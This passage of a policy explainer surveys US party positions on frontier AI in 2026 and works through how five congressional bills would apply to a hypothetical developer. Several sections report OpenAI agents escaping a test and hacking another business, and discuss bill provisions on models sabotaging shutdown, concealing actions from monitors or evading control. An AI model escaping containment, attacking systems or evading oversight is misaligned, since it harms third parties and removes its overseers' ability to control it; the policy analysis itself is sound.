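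The GUARD Act would be binding but would hardly affect frontier development. A company could keep training more capable models as long as it kept children away from its AI companions. Republicans can also support such a bill without defying Trump. When he signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025, Sacks said the administration would not target state laws that protect children online, and in March the White House asked Congress to pass child protections.

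Some conservatives make a broader argument that would also apply to frontier AI. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published the day after the assembly, argued that people who want to conserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of swift and radical change, whoever causes it. This is a natural argument for a conservative, but it does not settle how much change is too much or who should stop it.

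Some conservatives who worry about AI also distrust government regulation. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative shared Sanders's concerns about lost jobs, lost privacy and the power of Silicon Valley. The writer was still reluctant to call for new regulations, arguing that sweeping interventions usually "create more problems than they solve". This reluctance may partly explain why widespread conservative alarm has led to few bills about frontier models.

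### Governors and state authority

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, objected to Trump's December 2025 order on constitutional grounds. "An executive order can't block states," he argued, and he insisted that Florida would keep regulating AI (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He therefore supports binding rules made by states. He is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Trump's order relies on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money, which may still work.

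Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, made the same argument in November 2025, writing, "There should not be a moratorium on states rights for AI." An appeal to state authority is about who should make the rules, so a governor could use it to defend a strict safety law or to oppose having any law at all.

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, did more to slow data centre construction than any Republican in Congress. In August 2026 he paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and in September he halted their environmental permits. Lacalle, in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026), estimated that the Texas pause put almost 20% of planned American data centre capacity at risk of delay, though he strongly opposes such measures and his figure may be too high. Abbott lost his seat in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat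 who promised to turn the pause into a formal moratorium.

Other Republicans prefer milder measures. Senator Roger Marshall said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoria because "people in Kansas are on fire", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed making technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need. Democrats blocked his bill, which Trump said he would have signed. Republicans can therefore take up complaints about power bills without opposing the White House.

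### Legislators who want safety and a lead

Jay Obernolte of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas accept that America is in an AI race and want federal safety rules to help it win. In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The bill would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since rewritten the bill and may proceed without Obernolte because he had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

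Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems. Moran summed up his case in the title of an essay, "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely". In November he became one of three chairs of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen House members from both parties. They plan to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions so that Congress can respond.

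Both men want binding rules, and Obernolte's bill would allow a pause in an emergency. Their position addresses Johnson's fear of losing to China better than the populists' does, because a company that has prepared for a shutdown can keep working until it needs one. But a kill switch helps only if people notice the problem in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

### Which Republican measures would slow AI down?

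In December the Associated Press reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development, but the version CityNews carried did not name the proposals. The most likely ones are below, along with others that would regulate AI without slowing it. Mike Lawler, a congressman from New York, sponsored one of them.

| Measure | Republican sponsor | What it would do | Effect on the pace of frontier AI |
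|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Require government evaluation before release | Could delay or block a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | Require audits and allow emergency suspensions | Slows development only in an emergency |
| Data centre moratorium (a call, not a bill) | Hawley | Halt construction until power customers have guarantees | Could slow training as computing power runs short |
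| GRID Act | Hawley | Make data centres supply their own power | Could slow construction |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran | Require a way to shut systems down | Little, unless someone uses it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler | Have a federal agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Little |
| GUARD Act | Hawley and four others | Ban AI companions for minors | Little |

Only Hawley's evaluation bill and the FRONTIER Act would let the government hold back a particular model, and they do not amount to pacing because they would not slow the whole industry. By early November, no Republican had signed on to the bills that go furthest. Heffernan counted 12 cosponsors of the House bill to ban superintelligence and 20 of the House bill for a data centre moratorium, all Democrats.

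### How much does the dissent matter?

The largest Republican revolt was over state authority. In July 2025 all but one Republican senator voted against a federal ban on state AI laws. Republicans were less willing to publicly oppose Trump's order against those laws. Democrats introduced a bill to repeal it in March 2026, and the six senators and five representatives named in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) were all Democrats.

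The political risk for Republicans who dissent is hard to measure. Trump's attacks on people who want a slowdown give ambitious Republicans a reason to keep quiet. Bannon criticised the administration over the December order in a post on X that was later deleted. Money may be less of a threat than it looks, since Leading the Future's attack on its first target, the New York Democrat Alex Bores, boosted his campaign. Hawley called for a moratorium after heavy Republican losses, so he may have decided that siding with the industry had become riskier than opposing it.

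Few of the dissenters hold powerful posts. Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, so he can hold hearings but can't bring his bill to the floor. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sided with Trump at a September event described in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has more power than any of them, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed him among the lawmakers behind a revived AI safety bill. Republican chairmen will lose their posts in January.

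After that, their votes will matter more than their titles. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need four Republicans even if they all vote together. Five Republicans have already signed on to the GUARD Act. The FRONTIER Act started in the House with six sponsors from both parties. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats of their own, about 31 Republican representatives.

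Republicans are most willing to overrule the White House on chip exports. Johnson opposes slowing AI development in the US but supports adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal for that bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Republicans can vote for such a ban without accepting any limits on American AI developers.

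## What do Democrats want, and where do they disagree?

Nearly all prominent Democrats want binding rules for frontier AI. They disagree about whether the law should also slow development, and about which of AI's possible harms matters most.

### What Biden's order did

When Democrats last held the White House, they demanded information from AI companies but did not try to slow them down. In his executive order of 30 October 2023, Biden based these demands on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private companies for national defence. Any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, its safety test results, and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

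As far as outsiders knew, no company had yet trained a model above the main threshold, so the order mostly concerned future models. It also gave officials no power to block a model, even if its test results were bad.

Delegates adopted the Democratic Party's current platform in August 2024. It still referred to a second term for Biden, who had left the race a month earlier. It supported his approach of promoting AI while managing its risks, and did not call for a pause. The party's formal position is therefore still binding rules for AI without a slowdown in its development.

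When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, companies no longer had to report large training runs and their test results to the government. The Commerce Department had started to demand these reports but had not finished the rule to make them routine. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up to test models, survived under new names. The reporting requirement probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed, but officials might have known more about what the agents could do. Many Democrats now want Congress to pass a law instead, partly because a president cannot repeal a law alone.

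### From a ban to a friendlier line

Three days after the midterms, a party insider described the Democrats' AI strategy to Irwin, Hashim and Ford: "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark" (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026).

Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, leads the members who want the strictest limits. On 23 September, he and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator is running. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, called for the same ban and pause on 4 November, the day after the election, and wanted them on the agenda for "Day 1" of the new Congress. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reposted her message the next day, adding "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

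Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December and said he would reintroduce the bill in January. According to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, he argued that regulators would act at once against an unsafe toy or a restaurant that served contaminated food, yet companies face no comparable checks when they build systems that might end human life. He admitted that his critics might be right that AI will develop safely, but said he would rather take the precaution.

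Ro Khanna's pause is narrower and applies to AI that improves itself. In September he also called for a federal agency to certify models, as existing agencies do for nuclear plants and aircraft, with criminal penalties for releasing a model without a certificate. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants a technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Under such a system, a company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. This would delay each release by the length of the review, and possibly by much more, because there is no agreed way to test whether a frontier model is safe, as there is for aircraft.

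Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu would let development continue under federal oversight, with strong emergency powers. Trahan has become stricter since the summer. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) said that safety and transparency rules like those in her original FRONTIER Act had once seemed the most she could get from a Republican Congress, and were now "table stakes". Her new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies and make developers report near misses. It would also let the government pause a model if its developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. Lieu's kill switch bill addresses models that go wrong after they are built, and he considers it complementary to bills on testing.

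Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, she wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports.

The party's leaders have been less specific. On television on 13 September, Hakeem Jeffries asked Congress to act urgently, including to "slow down the pace of development", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). That puts him at pacing or something stricter, at least on that day, but he did not name a bill that would do it. Chuck Schumer, who will probably be the Senate majority leader, spoke on 5 November about his priorities for 2027 and promised to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres, which would not require slowing the development of any model.

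Irwin and colleagues found that business-friendly Democrats often want milder versions of the left's proposals. These Democrats prefer community compensation agreements to a moratorium on data centres, and pacing to a ban on advanced AI development. The debate has moved far enough that pacing, which few politicians had discussed before September, can now count as the moderate option.

Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey has closer ties to the industry than most. He co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Jeffries launched in late 2025. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that Think Big, the Democratic arm of the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future, had endorsed him but spent no money on him. Endorsements reflect what donors hope a member will do, so they can be a misleading guide to the member's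 own positions. For example, Think Big also endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act.

Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, thinks the commission's members are too closely tied to big technology companies. The New Republic's *This could be the biggest issue of 2027* lists the members as Gottheimer, Lieu, Valerie Foushee, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren. But Lieu wrote the kill switch bill, and Foushee joined Casar in August on a bill to prevent mass unemployment from AI. These bills suggest that the members don't simply follow the industry, and that the commission brings together the party's factions rather than being one itself.

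### The likely candidates for 2028

Stokel-Walker counts Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Ossoff, Harris and Buttigieg among the leading potential candidates for president. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut may also run.

| Possible candidate | Statement or action | Closest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Co-sponsors the Sanders–Casar bill | Pause and superintelligence ban |
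| Gavin Newsom | On 18 September 2026, ordered California officials to speed up two AI laws and explore requiring a kill switch | Binding rules |
| Pete Buttigieg | On 13 September 2026, asked for regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation, and a kill switch | Binding rules |
| Chris Murphy | In September 2026, wanted regulation that lets research continue without destroying people | Binding rules |
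| Kamala Harris | In November 2023, as vice president, argued that some technology companies put profit first when governments do not regulate them | Binding rules, as of 2023 |
| JB Pritzker | In September 2026, called for "immediate action from the industry and Washington" | Unclear |
| Jon Ossoff | On 3 November 2026, attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley" in his victory speech | Unclear |

Of these seven, only Ocasio-Cortez has put her name to a ban, and her reason differs from Sanders's. In an email to supporters, she took the safety concerns seriously but wrote that "the biggest threat to humanity are the tech oligarchs themselves". Buttigieg was unusual in addressing how rules could keep up with the technology, suggesting a framework that officials could change every 30 days.

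Potential Democratic candidates for 2028 talk about technology more than they did. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the research firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 of them. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. But the press releases mentioned data centres and phones in schools most often, and Reset Tech, which commissioned the count, campaigns for technology regulation. The count is therefore weak evidence that Democrats want to slow frontier AI, though it is good evidence that they think technology can win them votes.

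In April, Democratic strategists were telling midterm candidates not to antagonise wealthy pro-AI groups, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*. By September, Barack Obama was privately urging donors and lawmakers to prepare a framework for a public debate on AI.

Democratic strategists are still working out how to talk to voters about AI. On 13 November a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced research into this, with an initial budget of $1.1 million. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported no findings because the research was just beginning. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, also wanted the party to be ready if worse AI incidents happened in the next year. The data analyst David Shor told Democrats meeting in Denver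 that week that they were watching "the birth of a new political issue".

### Different worries lead to different policies

Much of the disagreement comes from what each Democrat is afraid of.

A politician who fears losing control of AI will want to restrict the models themselves, through tests, pauses or bans. On 5 November, METR published new evidence for this fear in a study of Anthropic based on internal measurements and staff interviews. METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research caused most of the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of training a model by itself. The study supports Khanna's decision to single out self-improvement, but outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted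 most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Sanders's other evidence was weaker. He cited recent failures in email, banking and air travel as possible signs of "catastrophic breakdowns" to come. The Trump administration says the outages were not linked to one another (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Even if AI had no part in them, the outages show how much damage a capable attacker could do, but they don't show that AI is already escaping control.

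Some Democrats who worry about job losses propose taxes and retraining. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a "token tax" on all companies that use AI, to pay for food aid and health care. She also wanted companies that automate jobs away to pay for apprenticeships. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* described her plan in June. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a trust fund that could retrain workers. These policies address a different problem from safety tests. They would do little to stop a rogue model, while tests would not protect jobs, because an AI that passed them could replace workers more easily.

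Democrats who worry mainly about concentrated wealth want to change who owns AI companies or who profits from them. Sanders has proposed that the public own half of America's AI companies and that every American receive a $1,000 dividend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. House Democrats have drafted a resolution against bailing the companies out if the market crashes.

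Public ownership could conflict with Sanders's wish for a pause. If every voter received a dividend from AI profits, a pause would cost them money. But a government with half the shares could tell the companies to slow down without passing another law.

Progressives also disagree about whether better ownership of AI would be enough. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes some activists who think AI can bring prosperity if it is governed well, and others who think it is inherently exploitative. Activists who see AI as a source of prosperity have reason to want its profits shared, while those who see it as exploitative have reason to want less of it altogether. At one workshop, about half the participants used AI regularly, and about half thought it caused more problems than it solved.

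Democrats concerned about energy bills favour rules on data centres and their power supply. Schumer wants to protect consumers from the cost, and New York has passed a data centre moratorium. The New Republic's *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI* criticises many Democrats' advertisements for treating data centres as a local problem of electricity prices and corrupt officials, and argues that they should also make the case for clean energy. If data centres paid for their own clean power, the energy complaint would mostly disappear and frontier development could continue at full speed.

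Voters often hold several of these worries at once. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a congressional candidate in rural Virginia wrote that people asked about AI at every event in the first week of the campaign. Parents asked about addiction and scams, and a watermelon grower wondered whether "rogue bots" might kill everyone. The candidate thought the argument about extinction matters but is only part of a larger conflict over who benefits from AI.

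Legal liability could satisfy several factions. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. Democrats who fear rogue agents might like the bill because it gives developers a reason to be careful, and those who resent AI companies' wealth might like it because it would make the companies pay for the harm they cause. But lawsuits could not compensate anyone for human extinction, and they would do little about lost jobs, since replacing a worker is usually legal.

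### Objections inside the party

Trahan opposes the Sanders–Casar approach. "A permanent ban with no path to passage, that doesn't protect anyone," she told Politico in September. She also thought outright bans could provoke a backlash and ruin the chance of passing sensible rules. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, replied that she was conceding too much, because the industry was much weaker politically than it had been a year earlier. He also worried that a narrow deal on safety would leave companies free to harm the economy or build more data centres.

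Trahan is right that the ban won't become law under Trump. But Hauser's point has some merit, since the election strengthened the Democrats' position and Trahan then asked for more than she had in the summer. A bill that cannot pass may still make a milder bill look reasonable. The ban would become a problem if its supporters voted against the milder bill, and most of them have not said whether they would.

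McMorrow raised the objection about China in June, when she called a moratorium "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated given this is a global arms race". Her argument is close to Johnson's, but she wanted reviews of frontier models before release and stronger chip export controls, neither of which Johnson's self-policing requires. Trahan considers the China argument "debunked". She points out that California is still home to many of the world's top AI companies, though its frontier AI law has been in force since January.

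Her findings are good evidence against the claim that any rule would mean losing the race. But California's law mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents, so we can learn little from its first year about the downsides of a pause. Supporters of a pause need a different answer to the concern about losing the race, such as the treaty Sanders hopes for or the chip controls Amodei wants.

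Some Democrats also worry about losing AI's benefits. Lofgren wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", and McMorrow said that people in Michigan did not wholly dislike AI. She had met a construction worker who welcomed the work from data centres but did not want to build something that would spy on him.

A man who said he had terminal lung cancer raised this objection with Ansari, asking her to reconsider her pause because AI research might save his life. Researchers could keep using existing models during a pause, so some of that research could continue. But if the next model would have found a treatment, a year's delay could lead to deaths. Nobody knows how likely that is. Ansari's case depends on the risk of catastrophe being large enough to outweigh those possible deaths.

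The ban's definitions are also vague. The bill covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Models already beat most people at many intellectual tasks, and there is no agreed list of domains to count. A developer might not know whether the ban covers a model until after training it, when the offence would already have happened. Trahan's approach partly avoids this problem by letting officials judge a particular model and its risks, but it gives them more discretion, which a president like Trump could decline to use.

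### What Democrats can do in January

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing, liability and energy costs, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Leaders of the tax-writing committees also want to consider taxing AI and data centres and rolling back a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately.

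Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, likewise expected stiff opposition from his administration. In the week of the Republican defeat, Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Democrats would need dozens of Republicans to override a veto, so most of what they can achieve without his signature will come from investigations.

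A congressional committee can subpoena a company's documents or an executive's testimony, and the president can't veto the subpoena. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies could ignore that request while Democrats were in the minority. From January, the same members could follow it with subpoenas, perhaps for the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

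Congress has limited power to enforce subpoenas. If a witness defies one, Congress can hold the witness in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can sue instead, which may take years. AI companies would probably cooperate anyway, because they have reputations to protect and may want to influence the laws that follow. Officials whom Democrats question about chip sales have less reason to cooperate.

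Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, such as those that fund the government and the armed forces. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. The White House tried this in 2025 but failed to get a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill. Democrats would face similar difficulties, since they need 60 votes in the Senate and might share the blame for a government shutdown. Spending bills are also better suited to controlling agencies than companies. It would be much easier for Congress to give the federal testing office more money, or to forbid the Justice Department to spend anything on lawsuits against state AI laws, than to write a licensing system into a spending bill.

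National Law Review gives child safety and chip export controls the best chance of becoming law, and suggests that a comprehensive AI law may have to wait until after 2028 unless there is a major incident. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, is more optimistic, telling Reuters in a report republished by Claims Journal that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He also thought that a crisis might overcome Trump's opposition.

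## What would the bills before Congress do to a frontier developer?

Five bills in Congress would most change how a frontier developer works. The mildest would make companies keep a working off switch, and the strictest would stop them from training their next model. None had reached a floor vote by late September 2026, although ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will expire, but sponsors can reintroduce it with changes, as Sanders plans to do. This section describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, before Trahan's rewrite.

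| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) |
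| Who it covers | Anyone developing advanced AI | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big companies | Companies earning $500 million a year from models that cost over $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Owners and builders of AI data centres |
| Trigger | Development, reportedly above 10^25 operations | Training, release or a safety incident | Offering a model to customers; a serious incident | Release | Construction or upgrading |
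| Main duty | Stop until a regulator is running, then get approval; never build superintelligence | Publish safety plans and test results, report incidents, accept audits | Keep the ability to shut the model down | Take part in Energy Department tests | Halt the work |
| Who can stop a model, and on what finding | A new AI department, if the model breaks its rules or is superintelligence | Commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Homeland security secretary, on finding that a serious incident has occurred | No one by a finding of danger, but the law bars release if the developer has not complied | Nobody |
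| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | At least $1 million a day | No fine |
| State law | Sponsors' summary mentions no preemption | Blocks new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | No preemption | No known preemption | No preemption |
| Stage reached | Introduced 23 September 2026 | In House committees since 23 July 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In Senate committee since 29 September 2025 | In Senate committee since 25 March 2026 |

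The 10^25 figure is the least certain in the table. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no threshold for the pause.

A hypothetical company is about to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the reported Sanders–Casar threshold and five times the 10^26 in the FRONTIER and Risk Evaluation bills. Over the past three years the company has earned $11 billion, about $10 million a day, and spent $15 billion on AI. Last year it earned well over $500 million by selling online access to its models, which it trains in a data centre it already owns. In this example, each bill has become law without the others, and officials have written the rules it calls for.

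### Before training

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not start until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models, which could easily take more than a year. Executives who broke the pause would risk up to 20 years in prison, and the company would risk a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving it. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

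The FRONTIER Act would let the company train without asking permission, but it would have to prepare first. The bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large" one has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The example company is in the top tier, so it would need:

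- a current registration with the Commerce Department;
- a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, which it must follow;
- a yearly audit, by a firm with no financial stake in it, of whether it follows the plan;
- an evaluator with a government licence, who judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

The evaluator would have unredacted access to the company's records and systems and would report to the government at least every six months. It could recommend changes but could not forbid the training. The penalty for training without a registration would be $10,000 a day, about a thousandth of this company's revenue, while the penalty for having no safety plan could reach $1 million a day.

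Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the Risk Evaluation Act would stop the company from training. The data centre moratorium would not either, because the company already has its building. But the company could not expand or upgrade that building, and would have to stop work on any half-built site. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) does not define "upgrading", so replacing old chips with new ones might also be illegal. The moratorium would therefore affect the company's next model more than its current one.

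The moratorium could also last a very long time, because it would end only when Congress had passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the industry's wealth with the public, kept data centres from raising electricity bills, and let communities veto nearby data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

A developer could not get around the moratorium by building abroad, because the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country, ally or rival, has laws that meet all of the bill's conditions, so the ban would cut most of the world off from American AI chips on the day the bill took effect.

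### At release

The Sanders–Casar bill is again the strictest. After the pause, the company would need federal approval to deploy the model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the model turned out to be superintelligence, the new department would supervise its destruction.

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the company would have to put its model through the Energy Department's tests before releasing it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists classified evaluations, third-party assessments, and attacks at least as strong as those people use to get around a model's safeguards. Releasing the model without complying would cost the company at least $1 million a day, a tenth of its revenue.

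The programme is meant to give Congress evidence on which to base regulation, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore probably release a model that did badly in testing. Officials would also draw up options for the most extreme cases, including nationalisation, which would require a further law.

The FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish a report on the model by the day of release, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. The company could black out trade secrets as long as the Commerce Department got the full version. The bill has no waiting period, so it would barely delay the release if the company did its tests during training anyway.

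The Kill Switch Act would require the company to be able to stop the model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the details. A company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably do most of this already. A company that publishes its model's weights would have more difficulty, since it cannot switch off other people's copies. The bill would require officials to consider whether weights are available when they decide which companies and models to cover, but it provides no way to shut down a downloaded copy.

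### After an agent escapes a test

Now suppose one of the company's agents breaks out of a test before release and hacks another business, much as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer would have to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. This deadline wouldn't have helped in July, because OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, not to disclose it. An evaluator inside the company might help detect a breach sooner.

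The commerce secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing within the first ten days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Defying it would cost up to $10 million a day, which is all of the example company's revenue, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

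The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) might not apply. It counts sabotage of a shutdown command, concealment from monitors and loss of control as serious incidents only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agent got out. The company's lawyer would reply that the bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing". Another reason the bill might not apply is that it covers models that a company offers to others, and the company had not yet released this one.

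This is a serious flaw, because the sponsors want the bill to deal with such events. In August, Lieu cited models' unauthorised hacks of other companies when he called for the bill to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Congress could fix the flaw by ending the exception whenever a model affects a computer its developer has no permission to use.

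If the act did apply, the company would have 15 days to report, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This may be difficult, because breaking into a system takes much the same skills as finding the flaws its owner should fix. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the escape would count as an "adverse AI incident", the kind of event the Energy Department would test for. The data centre moratorium has no provision for escapes.

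### Defining superintelligence and catastrophe

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their 3 September summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban using that definition might have covered some existing models. By 23 September, when they introduced the bill, they had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new wording doesn't list the domains or specify which humans the AI must outperform.

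Regulators could not directly test the other part of the definition, whether an AI could destroy or disempower humanity. They would have to infer it from related skills, such as hacking, copying itself or designing a virus, and set a threshold for each.

According to a Congress Docket summary, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also defines superintelligence by superhuman performance, but adds other features, including the ability to work autonomously for a long time. A vague definition does less harm in their bill, where it mainly determines what the Energy Department studies, than in the Sanders–Casar bill, where it determines who goes to prison.

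The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Ten thousand separate frauds would not count, however much they cost in total. The Kill Switch Act would set a lower threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but it would be met only after the harm had happened.

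The commerce secretary's power depends on the word "imminent", which the FRONTIER Act defines loosely as "present or impending". A secretary could argue that a model poses a present risk of a disaster that may itself be years away. A cautious secretary could therefore stop many models, subject to court review, but the bill does not require the secretary to act.

The act also treats a model as acceptably safe only if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. If evaluators expected it to save 200 lives through medical research, it could pass. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but nobody can estimate such numbers well for a new frontier model, and the company will know much more about the benefits than anyone knows about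 the dangers.

### Does computing power still track danger?

How soon a compute threshold goes out of date depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a model as capable as the one in the example would need 2.5 × 10^26 operations next year and 1.25 × 10^26 the year after. It would fall below the 10^26 threshold after about two years and four months, and below 10^25 after just over five and a half years. If the compute halved every six months, both times would be half as long. The lower Sanders–Casar threshold would therefore last longer, but it would cover more companies from the start.

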